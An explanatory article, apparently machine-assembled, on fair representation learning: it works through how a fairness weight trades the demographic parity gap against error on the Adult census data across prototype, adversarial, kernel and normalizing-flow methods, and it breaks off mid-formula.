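# The accuracy–fairness trade-off in fair representation learning: how one weight moves the demographic parity gap against the error rate

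## Fair representations and the demographic parity gap

Fair representation learning is a family of machine-learning methods for predicting something about people without letting the prediction depend on a group they belong to, such as their sex or race. An encoder, usually a neural network, turns each person's record into a new set of numbers, called the representation, which should keep the information that helps predict the outcome and remove the information that reveals the group. A classifier then makes its predictions from the representation alone. When the outcome is more common in one group than in the other, these two aims conflict, because information about the outcome is then also information about the group. Making predictions fairer in this sense therefore usually makes them less accurate. Before training, the designer sets a number called the fairness weight, which controls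 how much the training favours fairness over accuracy.

### The Adult data

One example is the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Adult* data set (1996), which holds 48,842 records that Barry Becker extracted from the 1994 US census. The task is to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Researchers commonly drop the records with missing entries, which leaves 45,222.

The input, X, is a person's record (age, education, occupation, weekly hours and so on). The label, Y, is 1 for people with incomes above $50,000 and 0 for everybody else. The sensitive attribute, A, is the group membership that decisions should not depend on, here sex, which the data set codes as male or female. The encoder maps X to the representation, Z, and the classifier maps Z to a prediction, Ŷ, which is also 1 or 0. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, write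 this as a chain, X → Z → Ŷ, in which the classifier gets information about a person only through Z.

In *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models*, Kenfack, Cresswell and colleagues (2026) use the running example of a bank that predicts whether a client's income will exceed $50,000, based on income data that is thirty years old. The sensitive attribute is gender, and they train a shared encoder to hide it.

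Deleting the sex column from the Adult dataset does not remove the information about sex, because the "relationship" column includes the values Husband and Wife. Even without that column, occupation and working hours differ between men and women, and a learning algorithm can combine many such weak clues into a good guess at a person's sex.

### Why clean the representation

In *Learning Fair Representations*, Zemel, Wu and colleagues (2013) chose to clean the representation rather than correct the decisions because they had two parties in mind, an idea from earlier work by Cynthia Dwork and others. An impartial party, perhaps a regulator, builds the mapping from people to representations. Vendors then build classifiers on the representations and pursue whatever objectives they like. The impartial party never has to inspect a vendor's model, because the vendor never receives the information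 it would need to discriminate.

In the loan example in *Provably Fair Representations* (McNamara, Ong and Williamson, 2017), a credit bureau prepares the data, a bank makes the decisions, and a government authority oversees both. The bureau does not need to know who repaid past loans, which helps because those records may belong to the bank. The drawback is what the paper calls a "cost of mistrust": a single trusted party with full access to the sensitive attribute could do better on the task than a bank that works from cleaned data. In research papers, the same team usually trains both the encoder and the classifier, so the separate parties are hypothetical, but McNamara and colleagues argue that dividing the roles improves transparency even within one organisation.

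The other attraction of a fair representation is that it can be reused for other prediction tasks. Zemel and colleagues trained one on the Adult data set with income as the target, sex as the sensitive attribute and age removed from the input, then used it to predict age. Compared with a linear predictor on the raw data, accuracy fell by less than 7% and their measure of discrimination by more than 97%. One extra task on one data set is thin evidence that representations transfer well, but it shows what a vendor might hope to get.

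### Error rates, base rates and parity

The error rate is the share of people whose predicted label differs from the recorded one, so it weights each group by its size. In the Adult data that Zhao and Gordon use, 67.3% of the people are men, so a mistake rate among men counts about twice as much as the same rate among women. A classifier that errs on 10% of men and 40% of women has an error rate of 19.8%. If it instead errs on 40% of men and 10% of women, its error rate rises to 30.2%. The joint error, which is the sum of the two groups' error rates, ignores group size and is 50% in both cases.

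A group's base rate is the share of its members whose true label is positive. On Adult, the base rate is 0.310 for men, 0.113 for women, and 0.246 overall.

Demographic parity, or statistical parity, holds when the decision is independent of the sensitive attribute. With two possible decisions this comes down to equal rates of positive decisions in the two groups. The demographic parity gap measures the departure from it:

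gap = | P(Ŷ = 1 given A = 0) − P(Ŷ = 1 given A = 1) |

This formula does not use the true labels. A classifier can therefore have a gap of zero while choosing the wrong people in both groups, or a large gap while making no mistakes. For example, a perfect predictor on Adult, which reproduces every recorded label, makes a positive decision for 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women, so its gap is 0.310 − 0.113 = 0.197. This gap comes entirely from the difference in the labels. A classifier that achieves parity on Adult must therefore depart from some of the recorded labels, and whether that is a fault depends on what one thinks of those labels.

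Equalized odds, unlike demographic parity, depends on the true labels. It requires both groups to have equal true positive rates (the share of truly positive people who get a positive decision) and equal false positive rates (the share of truly negative people who get one). Zhao, Coston and colleagues (2019) note in *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* that a perfect predictor satisfies equalized odds whatever the base rates, since its true positive rate is 1 and its false positive rate is 0 in both groups. When base rates differ, only a useless classifier can satisfy both equalized odds and demographic parity.

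In *Fairness Metrics*, Garg, Villasenor and Foggo (2020) construct a loan example small enough to check by hand. A model predicts who would repay among 60 people in an orange group and 40 in a blue group.

| | Orange group | Blue group |
|---|---|---|
| People | 60 | 40 |
| Would repay | 40 | 20 |
| Predicted to repay | 36 | 12 |
| Predicted to repay, and would | 28 | 8 |
| Base rate | 66.7% | 50.0% |
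| Rate of positive decisions | 60.0% | 30.0% |
| Error rate | 33.3% | 40.0% |
| True positive rate | 70.0% | 40.0% |
| False positive rate | 40.0% | 20.0% |

The base rates differ by 0.167 but the parity gap is 0.30, so this model widens a difference already in the outcomes. It also fails equalized odds, because both the true positive rate and the false positive rate differ between the groups. Its overall error rate is 36% and its joint error is 73.3%.

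### Average scores and thresholded decisions

Most classifiers produce a score between 0 and 1, a kind of estimated probability, and a threshold (commonly 0.5) turns the score into a yes or no decision. Papers have used "parity gap" to mean either the difference between the groups' rates of positive decisions, as defined above, or the difference between their average scores.

The gap between two groups' average scores can differ widely from the gap between their rates of positive decisions. Suppose everyone in one group scores 0.4, while in the other group half the people score 0.8 and half score 0. Both averages are 0.4, so the score gap is zero. At a threshold of 0.5, nobody in the first group gets a positive decision but half of the second group does, so the decision gap is 0.5. At a threshold of 0.3, everyone in the first group and half of the second get positive decisions, so the decision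 gap is again 0.5 but now favors the first group. At 0.9, nobody gets a positive decision and the decision gap is zero.

*Retiring ΔDP* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) shows that the score gap is never larger than the decision gap averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, and that the decision gap always equals the score gap at one or more thresholds. The score gap can be much smaller than the average decision gap. In the example, the decision gap is 0.5 at every threshold up to 0.8 and zero above that, so it averages 0.4, while the score gap is zero.

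The gap in average scores is easier to reduce in training than the gap in decisions, because neural networks learn by gradual adjustments, and a score changes smoothly while a decision jumps from 0 to 1 at the threshold. Han and colleagues trained a network with a penalty on the score gap, using Adult and a newer census task about employment. The average scores of men and women were nearly the same, but the distributions still differed, which left room for a decision gap at other thresholds. They proposed measuring the area between the two groups' cumulative score curves, which is the decision gap averaged over every threshold and is zero only when parity holds at all of them. When they re-examined existing methods with this measure, the tension between fairness and accuracy looked stronger than it had under the older measures.

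A bank that changes its approval threshold from year to year has good reason to care about the gap at every threshold. When a classifier's threshold stays fixed, applicants experience the decision gap at that threshold, and "parity gap" refers to this gap from here on. Older results may report a score gap instead. For example, the discrimination measure of Zemel and colleagues averages the predictions without thresholding them.

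### What an independent representation guarantees

The impartial party can stop worrying about the vendors, as promised, if the representation is independent of the sensitive attribute, meaning that men's representations have the same distribution as women's. This independence must hold for combinations of features as well as for each feature alone.

A classifier on Z gives a positive decision to everyone whose representation falls inside a chosen region. If men and women have the same distribution over representations, every region contains the same share of men as of women, so every classifier has a demographic parity gap of zero. This holds even if the classifier was trained for a different task or designed to discriminate. *Generating Fair Universal Representations using Adversarial Models* (2019) states the result as a theorem for any algorithm that takes the representation as its input.

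Real encoders only come close to independence, but the argument extends to them. The total variation distance between the distributions of Z for men and women is the largest difference, over all regions of the representation, between the share of men and the share of women in a region. Zhao and Gordon use this distance as a ceiling on the parity gap of any classifier built on the representation. McNamara and colleagues give the same ceiling in a form that one can try to estimate. If e is the average of the error rates among men and among women for the best possible guesser of sex from Z, then no decision made from Z can have a gap above 1 − 2e. The ceiling is zero if the guesser does no better than a coin (e = 0.5), and 0.10 if e is 0.45. A vendor would reach this ceiling by making a positive decision exactly when the guesser predicts "man".

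If an auditor trains one classifier to guess the sensitive attribute and it fails, a better classifier may still succeed, so the test does not show how well the best possible one would do. *FARE* (2022) proposes that the party producing the data certify an upper bound on the demographic parity gap of every downstream classifier, including an adversarial user's.

Parity of a single decision is a much weaker property than independence of the whole representation. Suppose a representation has two numbers, a useful score that has the same distribution among men and women, and a copy of the sex column. A classifier that thresholds the score has a gap of zero, while one that thresholds the copy has a gap of 1. Post-processing, which changes a trained model's decisions without retraining it, can also achieve parity without an independent representation. If men and women get separate score thresholds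 so that 20% of each group pass, the decisions satisfy parity, but sex is still as easy to read from the underlying data as before. Someone who needs only one fair decision therefore doesn't need an independent representation, and insisting on one may remove information that the decision could have used harmlessly.

Zemel and colleagues' prototype system falls between the two properties. It describes each person by a set of weights over a few typical individuals and requires the *average* weights to match between the groups. Their classifier is linear in those weights, so equal average weights give equal average scores. But two groups can have the same average weights and different spreads, as in the example with 0.4, 0.8 and 0, so applying a threshold can still produce a gap in decisions.

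A representation that is independent of group membership in one population may not be in another, and no encoder can remove this limit. *Impossibility results for fair representations* (Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues, 2021) proves that only constant classifiers, which treat everybody alike, keep parity for every possible population. Suppose a region of the representation contains 20% of the men and 20% of the women in the census data. A bank branch next to a hospital may see many female doctors, so the region might contain 50% of its female applicants but still only 20% of its male applicants. A classifier that approves only applicants in this region would have a demographic parity gap of zero on the census data and 0.30 at the branch.

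One of their illustrations is less convincing. They contrast a training set of 10,000 people from one group and 20,000 from the other with a branch that has 80 and 37 applicants. Demographic parity compares the rates computed within each group, so a change in group sizes alone does not affect it. A change in who applies within a group does break the guarantee. Such changes are common in lending and admissions, so their warning still holds.

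### The two ends of a trade-off curve

Training the same learner at a series of fairness weights is called a sweep. Each weight gives one pair of error rate and parity gap, and these pairs make up the learner's trade-off curve.

Zhao and Gordon trained a network with three hidden layers and no fairness penalty, and measured an error rate of 15.7%, a joint error of 27.5% and a parity gap of 0.189. These figures work out to an error rate of about 19.5% for men and 8% for women. The parity gap is close to the 0.197 gap in the labels, so an ordinary accurate model on this data roughly reproduces the difference between men and women that the census recorded.

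The classifier at the other end of the trade-off always answers "no", predicting that nobody earns more than $50,000. It makes no positive decisions in either group, so its demographic parity gap is exactly zero, and it also satisfies equalized odds. It is wrong about everyone who earns more than $50,000, which gives an error rate of about 24.6% overall but only 11.3% among women. A representation made of pure noise produces the same result, because it is independent of sex and a vendor using it maximizes accuracy by predicting "no" for everybody.

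The error rates to compare on Adult therefore fall within a range of about nine percentage points. A fair model with 76% accuracy does barely better than always predicting the majority class.

Random choice can also reduce the gap without learning anything about fairness. Suppose that, for each person, a classifier uses the unpenalised model with probability one half and otherwise predicts "no". This halves both groups' rates of positive decisions, so the gap also halves, to about 0.095. The error rate is about 20.2%, midway between the rates for the unpenalised model and for always predicting "no". Varying the probability gives every point on the straight line between those two ends. A fair representation learner's encoder is worth using only if it gives a lower error rate than this line at the same gap.

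## How a weighted fairness penalty enters training

A neural network learns by repeating one small step many thousands of times. The training program takes a random batch of records and computes a loss, a number that is higher when the predictions are worse. It then calculates the gradient, which is how much the loss would change for a small change in each of the network's parameters, and moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss. For yes-or-no predictions, the usual loss is the log-loss, or cross-entropy. It averages minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to each recorded label, so a confident mistake raises the loss far more than a hesitant one.

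A fair representation learner trains in the same way on a longer sum:

total loss = prediction loss + λ × fairness penalty

The fairness weight, λ, multiplies both the penalty and its gradient, so it sets how strongly each training step favours fairness relative to accuracy. Since the parity gap changes in jumps, every method penalises a smoother quantity instead, and the main families of methods differ in which quantity they use. The notation also varies, with α, β and γ each standing for the fairness weight in one paper and something else in another.

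### Prototypes

Learned Fair Representations, the method of Zemel and colleagues, places K prototypes among the data. Each prototype v_k is an invented person with a value for every feature. The encoder describes person n by K probabilities, which are larger for closer prototypes and add up to 1:

M(n,k) = exp(−d(x_n, v_k)) / Σ_j exp(−d(x_n, v_j))

Here d is a squared distance in which each feature has its own learned importance. These importances can differ between groups because the same feature can mean different things in each. For example, good grades in economics may predict success at university in one community, while sporting excellence may predict it in another. The encoder therefore needs each person's group as an input.

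Each prototype also has a learned number w_k between 0 and 1, its own prediction of the label. A person's predicted score is the average of these numbers, weighted by the person's assignment probabilities: ŷ_n = Σ_k M(n,k)·w_k. Training minimises

L = A_z·L_z + A_x·L_x + A_y·L_y

- L_z is the fairness penalty. For each prototype it takes the average assignment in the protected group and in the rest of the population, and it adds up the absolute differences.
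- L_x measures lost information. It rebuilds each person's record as a weighted average of the prototypes and adds up the squared errors.
- L_y is the log-loss of the predicted scores, summed over people.

Only the ratios of the three weights affect which parameters minimise L, because multiplying all three by ten multiplies L by ten. Dividing L by A_y gives the general form above, with λ = A_z/A_y and a second free weight, A_x/A_y, on the reconstruction term. The balance between the terms also depends on the size of the data set, because L_x and L_y are sums over people while L_z is computed from averages. With twice as many similar records, L_x and L_y double and L_z does not change, so A_z would have to double to keep the same balance.

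A case with two prototypes and four people shows what L_z measures. Let w_1 = 0.9 and w_2 = 0.1.

| | Assignment to prototype 1 | Assignment to prototype 2 | Predicted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First man | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.74 |
| Second man | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.58 |
| First woman | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Second woman | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.34 |

The men's average assignments to the two prototypes are 0.7 and 0.3, and the women's are 0.4 and 0.6, so L_z = |0.7 − 0.4| + |0.3 − 0.6| = 0.6. The mean predictions are 0.66 for men and 0.42 for women, a score gap of 0.24. This gap equals the difference in average assignment (0.3) times the difference between the prototypes' predictions (0.8). Because each prototype's prediction w_k lies between 0 and 1, the score gap is at most half of L_z for any number of prototypes.

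Now suppose training moves the prototypes until both men have an assignment of 0.6 to prototype 1, while the women have 0.9 and 0.3. The average assignment is 0.6 in both groups, so L_z is zero, and both mean scores are 0.58. But the men score 0.58 each, and the women score 0.82 and 0.34. At a threshold of 0.5, both men pass and only one woman does, so the parity gap is 0.5 even though the fairness penalty is zero. Increasing A_z won't reduce the gap, because A_z multiplies L_z, which is already zero.

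Zemel and colleagues argue that a small L_z leaves little information about the group in Z. That is true of Z as they define it, a single prototype drawn at random with the probabilities M. If the average probabilities match, men and women draw each prototype equally often, and a vendor who receives only the number of the drawn prototype cannot produce any gap. Information about the group leaks when the vendor receives the list of probabilities, which the method's own prediction formula uses. In *The Variational Fair Autoencoder*, Louizos, Swersky and colleagues (2015) found that a random forest (a classifier that combines many decision trees) could recover the group from the prototype method's representation of Adult, even though that method had the highest accuracy and the lowest discrimination of those they compared.

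### Adversaries

According to lecture slides by Pitassi and Zemel (2019), *Approaches to Fair Classification*, the initial formulation used one network to predict the label from the representation and another to predict the group. The encoder was trained to make the label easy to predict and the group hard to predict. Alternating between these two aims proved unstable, so the formulation was replaced with a short list of prototypes, which was easier to optimise.

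Edwards and Storkey (2015), in *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*, returned to the two-network idea. The network that predicts the group is the adversary, and its success measures how much the representation reveals. Their loss is

L = α·C + β·D + γ·E

where C is the squared error of a decoder that rebuilds the input from the representation, E is the log-loss of the label predictor, and D is minus the log-loss of the adversary, so D is high when the adversary guesses well. The encoder, decoder and predictor minimise L while the adversary maximises it. The fairness weight is β. Without the other two terms the encoder could win by giving everybody the same representation.

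Training alternates between the two sides:

1. Take a batch, encode it, run the decoder, predictor and adversary on the result, and compute L.
2. Hold the adversary fixed and move the encoder, decoder and predictor one small step down the gradient of L.
3. Take another batch, hold those three networks fixed, and move the adversary one small step up the gradient.

The update lines in the printed algorithm swap the two sets of parameters, but the text has them right. The encoder and adversary have to stay roughly matched. Edwards and Storkey note that an adversary that is too good gives the encoder only weak gradients, while one that is too poor gives it uninformative ones. They found that it sometimes helped to pause the adversary when its accuracy rose above about 90% and the encoder when that accuracy fell below about 60%.

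Madras, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations*, kept this design and changed how the adversary keeps score. In their loss γ is the fairness weight, α multiplies the prediction loss and β the reconstruction error. For classification they set α = 1 and β = 0, which makes γ identical to λ. Their adversary maximises

(share of group 0 it labels 0) + (share of group 1 it labels 1) − 1

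An adversary that always predicts "man" uses no information about the individual, yet it is right for 67.3% of people in Adult. This formula correctly gives it a score of 1 + 0 − 1 = 0.

The formula also connects the adversary to the parity gap. Suppose a classifier approves 30% of men and 10% of women. An adversary could copy it by answering "man" for everyone approved and "woman" for everyone else. It would score 0.3 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.2, which is exactly the classifier's gap. An adversary can copy any classifier this way, so no vendor's gap can exceed the best possible adversary's score. This bound is the same as the 1 − 2e of McNamara and colleagues.

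### Gradient reversal, and one step at two weights

Many later learners skip the alternation and train everything in a single pass with a gradient reversal layer. Ganin and Lempitsky (2014), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, invented it for a different problem, in which an image classifier trained on one kind of picture (synthetic ones, say) has to work on another. They wanted features that do not reveal which kind of picture they came from. The layer sits between the encoder and the adversary. When data flows forward, the layer passes it on unchanged. When gradients flow back, it multiplies them by −λ. With learning rate μ, which sets the length of a step, the updates are:

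- encoder: subtract μ × (gradient of the prediction loss − λ × gradient of the adversary's loss)
- label predictor: subtract μ × gradient of the prediction loss
- adversary: subtract μ × gradient of the adversary's loss

The weight appears only in the encoder's line. The adversary learns at the same pace whether λ is 0.1 or 50.

Take one encoder parameter, θ, that sets how strongly weekly working hours enter the representation. Hours help to predict income, and they also help to guess sex. Suppose that θ is 0.5, that raising it slightly lowers the prediction loss at a rate of 0.4 and the adversary's loss at a rate of 0.3, and that μ is 0.1. One step gives

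new θ = 0.5 + 0.1 × (0.4 − 0.3λ)

| Fairness weight λ | θ after one step |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.540 |
| 0.1 | 0.537 |
| 1 | 0.510 |
| 5 | 0.390 |
| 50 | −0.960 |

Zhao and Gordon tried the four nonzero weights on Adult, with an adversary that has 50 units and takes the network's last hidden layer as input. The rates are invented. At λ = 0.1, the fairness term barely slows the growth of θ. The direction of change in θ reverses at λ = 4/3, and at λ = 5 the encoder starts to remove working hours even though they help predict income.

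At λ = 50 the step overshoots, so working hours now enter the representation almost twice as strongly as before, with the sign reversed. An adversary that had learned to predict "man" from high values is now wrong about most people. Its high loss makes the representation look fairer, although it reveals more than it did before. A few steps later the adversary will have learned the new sign, and the encoder will push in the opposite direction. Optimisers that rescale their steps reduce these swings but don't remove the cause.

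With alternating steps, the encoder and adversary share one loss, so β multiplies the adversary's gradient too. Under plain gradient descent, a larger β therefore also makes the adversary learn faster, a side effect that gradient reversal avoids. Edwards and Storkey used Adam, an optimiser that divides each parameter's step by the typical size of its recent gradients. This largely cancels β for the adversary, because β multiplies its entire training loss, but not for the encoder, where β changes the balance between several terms.

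Some current work scales the adversary's gradient by two weights. *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (2026) trains a text classifier with a reversal layer that multiplies gradients by −λ_adv, and it also multiplies the adversary's loss by λ_fair, which takes the values 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 1. The gradient that reaches the encoder is scaled by the product of the two, so how strongly the penalty acts on the encoder at a λ_fair of 0.5 depends on λ_adv.

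The trade-off depends on the adversary's training data as well as its weight. Beutel, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Data Decisions and Theoretical Implications when Adversarially Learning Fair Representations*, applied gradient reversal to the Adult data set and trained the adversary on a separate small sample of people whose sex was known. In most of their tests, even a sample of 500 people, about 1.5% of the training data, clearly affected fairness. A sample with equal numbers of men and women narrowed the fairness gaps much more than one with the data set's own proportions. It also reduced accuracy more, and the results varied less from run to run. Restricting the sample to people with one income label changes the goal from demographic parity to an equal error rate within that label.

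### Why a fooled adversary proves little

The guarantee from Madras and colleagues concerns the best possible adversary, but training may produce a weaker one. Edwards and Storkey's version explicitly requires the classifier to belong to a chosen class. Its gap is then at most the largest difference in positive answers between the groups that any classifier in that class can achieve. A trained adversary can fall short of this largest difference, which makes the representation look safer than it is. This can happen because the adversary's class is too simple, as when it has eight hidden units and the vendor's classifier has several hundred. The adversary may also be well below the best in its class because the encoder kept changing throughout its training, as in the step at λ = 50.

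Both *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* (2018) and *Adversarial Learned Fair Representations using Dampening and Stacking* (2022) warn of attackers stronger than the adversary used in training. In *Fair Normalizing Flows*, Balunović, Ruoss and Vechev (2021) tested such attackers on the Adult dataset. They trained the method of Madras and colleagues with an adversary that had one hidden layer of eight units and identified the group correctly 72.05% of the time. A larger network with three layers of 200 units reached 84.58% on the same representations. For a second adversarial method, MaxEnt-ARL, an outside attacker reached 85.18% after a simple preprocessing step, even though the method's own adversary reached exactly 50.00%, which would suggest perfect concealment.

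The relation between sex and income in Adult may have made the task harder for these encoders, but Balunović and colleagues also tested adversarial training on an example where fairness does not require giving up accuracy. The example has two groups of points in a plane, with equal base rates. Flipping the signs of one group's coordinates makes the groups coincide and keeps the labels easy to predict. In 100 runs from different random starting points, adversarial training rarely found a representation from which an attacker could identify a point's group no better than chance. Since a good solution existed, the difficulty there came from the training procedure.

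A sensible minimum test is to freeze the encoder, discard the adversary and train several new adversaries of different kinds. If any of them can predict the protected attribute, the representation still contains information about it.

### Comparing distributions directly

The two groups' representations can also be compared without an adversary. Louizos and colleagues start from a variational autoencoder, a network whose encoder turns each input into a small cloud of possible representations (a normal distribution), draws one at random and passes it to a decoder that tries to rebuild the input. Their decoder also receives the sensitive attribute. Since the decoder gets sex for free, the representation has less reason to carry it. This is not enough when the label is correlated with the group, because a representation that predicts the label then brings information about the group back in.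 So they subtract a penalty from the quantity that training maximises:

objective = autoencoder objective − β × MMD

The autoencoder objective already includes a prediction term with weight α. The fairness penalty has weight β and is subtracted because training maximizes the objective.

MMD, the maximum mean discrepancy, compares two samples through a kernel, a function k that is 1 for identical points and falls toward 0 as they move apart. The usual choice is k(x, x′) = exp(−c × squared distance), where c sets how fast similarity fades. Then

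MMD = average k within group 0 + average k within group 1 − 2 × average k between the groups

If the groups overlap completely, people are on average as similar to the other group as to their own, so the within-group and between-group terms of the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) cancel. With a Gaussian kernel and unlimited data, MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

For the four people with equal average assignments, the prototype penalty was zero, but MMD is positive. With the assignment to prototype 1 as a one-number representation, the men are at 0.6 and 0.6 and the women at 0.9 and 0.3. If c is 10, the average similarity is 1 among the men, 0.514 among the women (counting each woman's similarity to herself) and 0.407 between the groups. MMD is therefore 1 + 0.514 − 2 × 0.407 = 0.70. The weight now multiplies a nonzero penalty, so training will push the women's representations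 toward the men's, or the reverse.

The result depends on c. With c = 0.01, the same four people have an MMD of about 0.000002, because a kernel that fades so slowly captures little except the difference between the group averages. The parity gap at a threshold of 0.5 on the predicted scores is still 0.5. A small MMD therefore does not limit the gap, and a value of β that works with one kernel may have no effect with another.

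In each training step, the program encodes a batch of 100 people, splits the representations by group, computes the penalty and follows the gradient of the whole objective. Comparing every pair in the batch is slow, so Louizos and colleagues approximate the kernel with 500 random cosine features and compare the groups' averages of those features. They also multiply the penalty by the batch size, because the autoencoder objective is a sum over people and would otherwise outweigh it. With batches of 100, β = 1 therefore gives the raw MMD a weight of 100. They chose β on validation data and found that the penalty considerably reduced discrimination on Adult compared with the same autoencoder without it.

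A current example of the same idea applies it at the other end of the network. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer*, compare the two groups' predicted scores and leave the representation alone. They minimise

log-loss + α × D_CS + (β/2) × sum of squared parameters

Here α is the fairness weight, and β belongs to an ordinary penalty on large parameters that has nothing to do with groups. D_CS is the Cauchy-Schwarz divergence, which they estimate from the same three kernel averages as MMD:

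D_CS = log(average k within group 0) + log(average k within group 1) − 2 × log(average k between the groups)

MMD subtracts the similarities, while the Cauchy-Schwarz penalty, D_CS, takes their ratio. If all three averages shrink by half, MMD halves and D_CS stays the same. Liu and colleagues regard this as an advantage because the penalty then responds more to how well the groups overlap and less to the overall scale of the scores. In the four-person example, one group scores 0.58 and 0.58 and the other scores 0.82 and 0.34, which gives a D_CS of about 0.55 with c = 10. A penalty on the difference between average scores would be zero, because both groups average 0.58.

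They prove that for normal distributions D_CS is never larger than the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, and call it the tighter bound. But a smaller number is a tighter bound on the parity gap only if it is still above the gap, and the inequality alone does not show this. In the experiments on Adult, with sex as the sensitive attribute, a plain network had an accuracy of 85.6% and a parity gap of 0.165. The Cauchy-Schwarz penalty gave 83.3% and 0.024, and a penalty on the difference in average scores gave 82.4% and 0.013. The first penalty was more accurate and the second left a smaller gap, so this pair of results does not show which is better.

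Each training step compares all pairs in a batch, so doubling the batch size quadruples the computation needed for the penalty. Liu and colleagues set the kernel's width from the median distance between points, so the user doesn't have to choose it. The weight α is still hard to guess in advance, and they searched values from 0.000001 to 150.

### Normalizing flows

Adversaries and kernels both estimate the difference between the groups from samples. Balunović and colleagues wanted to calculate it instead, so they used normalizing flows, which are networks that can be run backwards to recover the one input behind each output. If they know how likely each input is, they can calculate how likely each representation is. They train a separate encoder for each group, with the aim of making the two encoders' outputs follow the same distribution.

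If both groups are equally common, the best adversary guesses whichever group is more likely to produce a given representation z. A normalizing flow can compute both likelihoods, so this adversary can be found directly. No adversary can be right more often than (1 + Δ)/2, where Δ is the total variation distance between the two groups' distributions of representations. Δ is also the upper limit on the demographic parity gap of any classifier that uses these representations.

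Δ has no useful gradient, since it depends on yes-or-no guesses, so training uses a smooth stand-in. Each step does the following:

1. Draw a batch from each group and encode it with that group's encoder.
2. For each representation, take the logarithm of its likelihood under its own group minus the logarithm of its likelihood under the other. Average these differences within each group to get L_0 and L_1.
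3. Move both encoders and the classifier down the gradient of γ·(L_0 + L_1) + (1 − γ)·(prediction loss).

L_0 + L_1 estimates the sum of the Kullback-Leibler divergences in both directions. Δ is at most half the square root of the true sum, so a true sum of 0.04 guarantees that Δ is at most 0.1.

The weight γ mixes the two losses, so that only the prediction loss counts at γ = 0 and only the fairness loss counts at γ = 1. Dividing the loss by 1 − γ recovers the general form with λ = γ/(1 − γ), so γ = 0.5 corresponds to λ = 1, γ = 0.9 to λ = 9 and γ = 0.99 to λ = 99. λ therefore rises much faster as γ approaches 1. One practical advantage of the mixture is that the two weights always add up to 1, so a strong preference for fairness doesn't lengthen the training steps as λ = 50 did above.

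For categorical data, which is how Balunović and colleagues prepared Adult, γ does not multiply a loss but controls the encoder's random choice between two ways of pairing the groups' records. The encoder is not trained with gradients. Suppose there are three kinds of record, with shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 among men and 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 among women. The first method sorts each group's kinds by how common they are and pairs them in order, so the men's first kind goes with the women's second, their second with the women's third, and their third with the women's first. The two groups' representations then have identical distributions. This gives the smallest possible Δ, but it may pair records of mostly high earners with records of mostly low earners. The second method protects accuracy by pairing only records with the same predicted label.

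On Adult, one such encoder reached a task accuracy of 84.43% and limited an outside adversary to 59.56% accuracy, below the calculated ceiling of 61.12%. The adversarial methods kept task accuracy at about 86% but let attackers reach 74.5% or more. The ceiling is less strict for the parity gap, since an adversary accuracy of 61.12% corresponds to Δ = 0.22, and Zhao and Gordon's unpenalised network had a gap of only 0.189. At this setting, the certificate prevents a vendor from discriminating heavily but would permit the gap that an ordinary vendor already produces.

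The ceiling also depends on how accurately the likelihoods of the inputs are estimated. If the estimate for each group is off by less than ε/2 in total variation, the true Δ can exceed the calculated one by at most ε, but Balunović and colleagues say that ε is often impractical to compute. They instead test the ceiling with trained adversaries, which came close to it without passing it. The method was meant to replace this kind of evidence, though the evidence is more convincing here because the adversaries came so close. With many features and few records, the estimates may be less accurate.

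### What a small penalty limits

A fairness penalty on the predictions affects only the classifier being trained, while one on the representation affects every vendor who might use the representation.

| Method | Fairness weight | What the penalty compares | What a small penalty limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned Fair Representations | A_z | Average prototype assignments | The score gap of any classifier that averages over prototypes |
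| Adversary on the representation | β, γ or λ | The adversary's success at guessing the group | The gap of every classifier in the adversary's class, if the adversary is the best in that class |
| Variational Fair Autoencoder | β | Kernel similarities of representations | Every classifier's gap if the true MMD is zero; no definite figure otherwise |
| Fair Normalizing Flows | γ | Likelihoods of representations | Every classifier's gap, if the estimated likelihoods are right |
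| Cauchy-Schwarz penalty | α | Kernel similarities of scores | Differences between the groups' scores from one classifier |

An adversary can fall on either side of this division. Madras and colleagues point out that an adversary can copy the classifier's decisions without access to the representation. If the adversary receives only those decisions, its best possible score is the classifier's own gap, so adversarial training reduces to adding that gap to the loss.

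One experiment compared ways of training a fair encoder on health insurance records, with age above or below 70 as the sensitive attribute. Encoders were trained on one task and frozen, and ordinary classifiers were then trained on their representations to predict ten other medical conditions. Fairness was measured by the equalized odds gap, the sum of the differences in false positive and false negative rates between the two age groups. When the adversary had received the representation as input, this gap was on average about 20% smaller than for a classifier trained directly on the data. The gap on the new tasks was about the same whether the encoder was trained with no fairness penalty, with a penalty on the network's predictions, or with an adversary that received only predictions and labels.

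## What the weight measures

If training could exactly minimise the error rate plus λ times the parity gap, the fairness weight λ would be the rate at which the designer accepts extra error to reduce the gap further. This follows from the Pareto front, the set of attainable pairs of error and gap for which neither can fall unless the other rises. At the minimum, reducing the gap slightly must raise the error by at least λ per unit of gap, and letting the gap grow slightly must lower the error by at most λ per unit, because otherwise one of these changes would lower the total. Where the front is smooth, the two rates are equal, so both must be λ. On a graph with the gap on the horizontal axis and the error on the vertical axis, the front therefore has slope −λ at the chosen point.

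With λ = 0.1, cutting the gap by one percentage point justifies up to 0.1 percentage points of added error, or ten more mistakes among 10,000 people. On Adult, replacing Zhao and Gordon's unpenalised network with a classifier that always predicts "no" adds about 0.47 percentage points of error for each percentage point of gap removed. Any useful learner should add less error than that per point.

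### The best classifier at a given weight

Sharma, Koç and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels*, give the classifier that minimises this total when it may use each person's group. It works from the label probability η, the chance that someone with a given record and group has a positive label. With no fairness penalty, the best classifier approves everyone whose η is above 1/2. With weight λ it approves when

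η > 1/2 + (2a − 1)λ / (2π_a)

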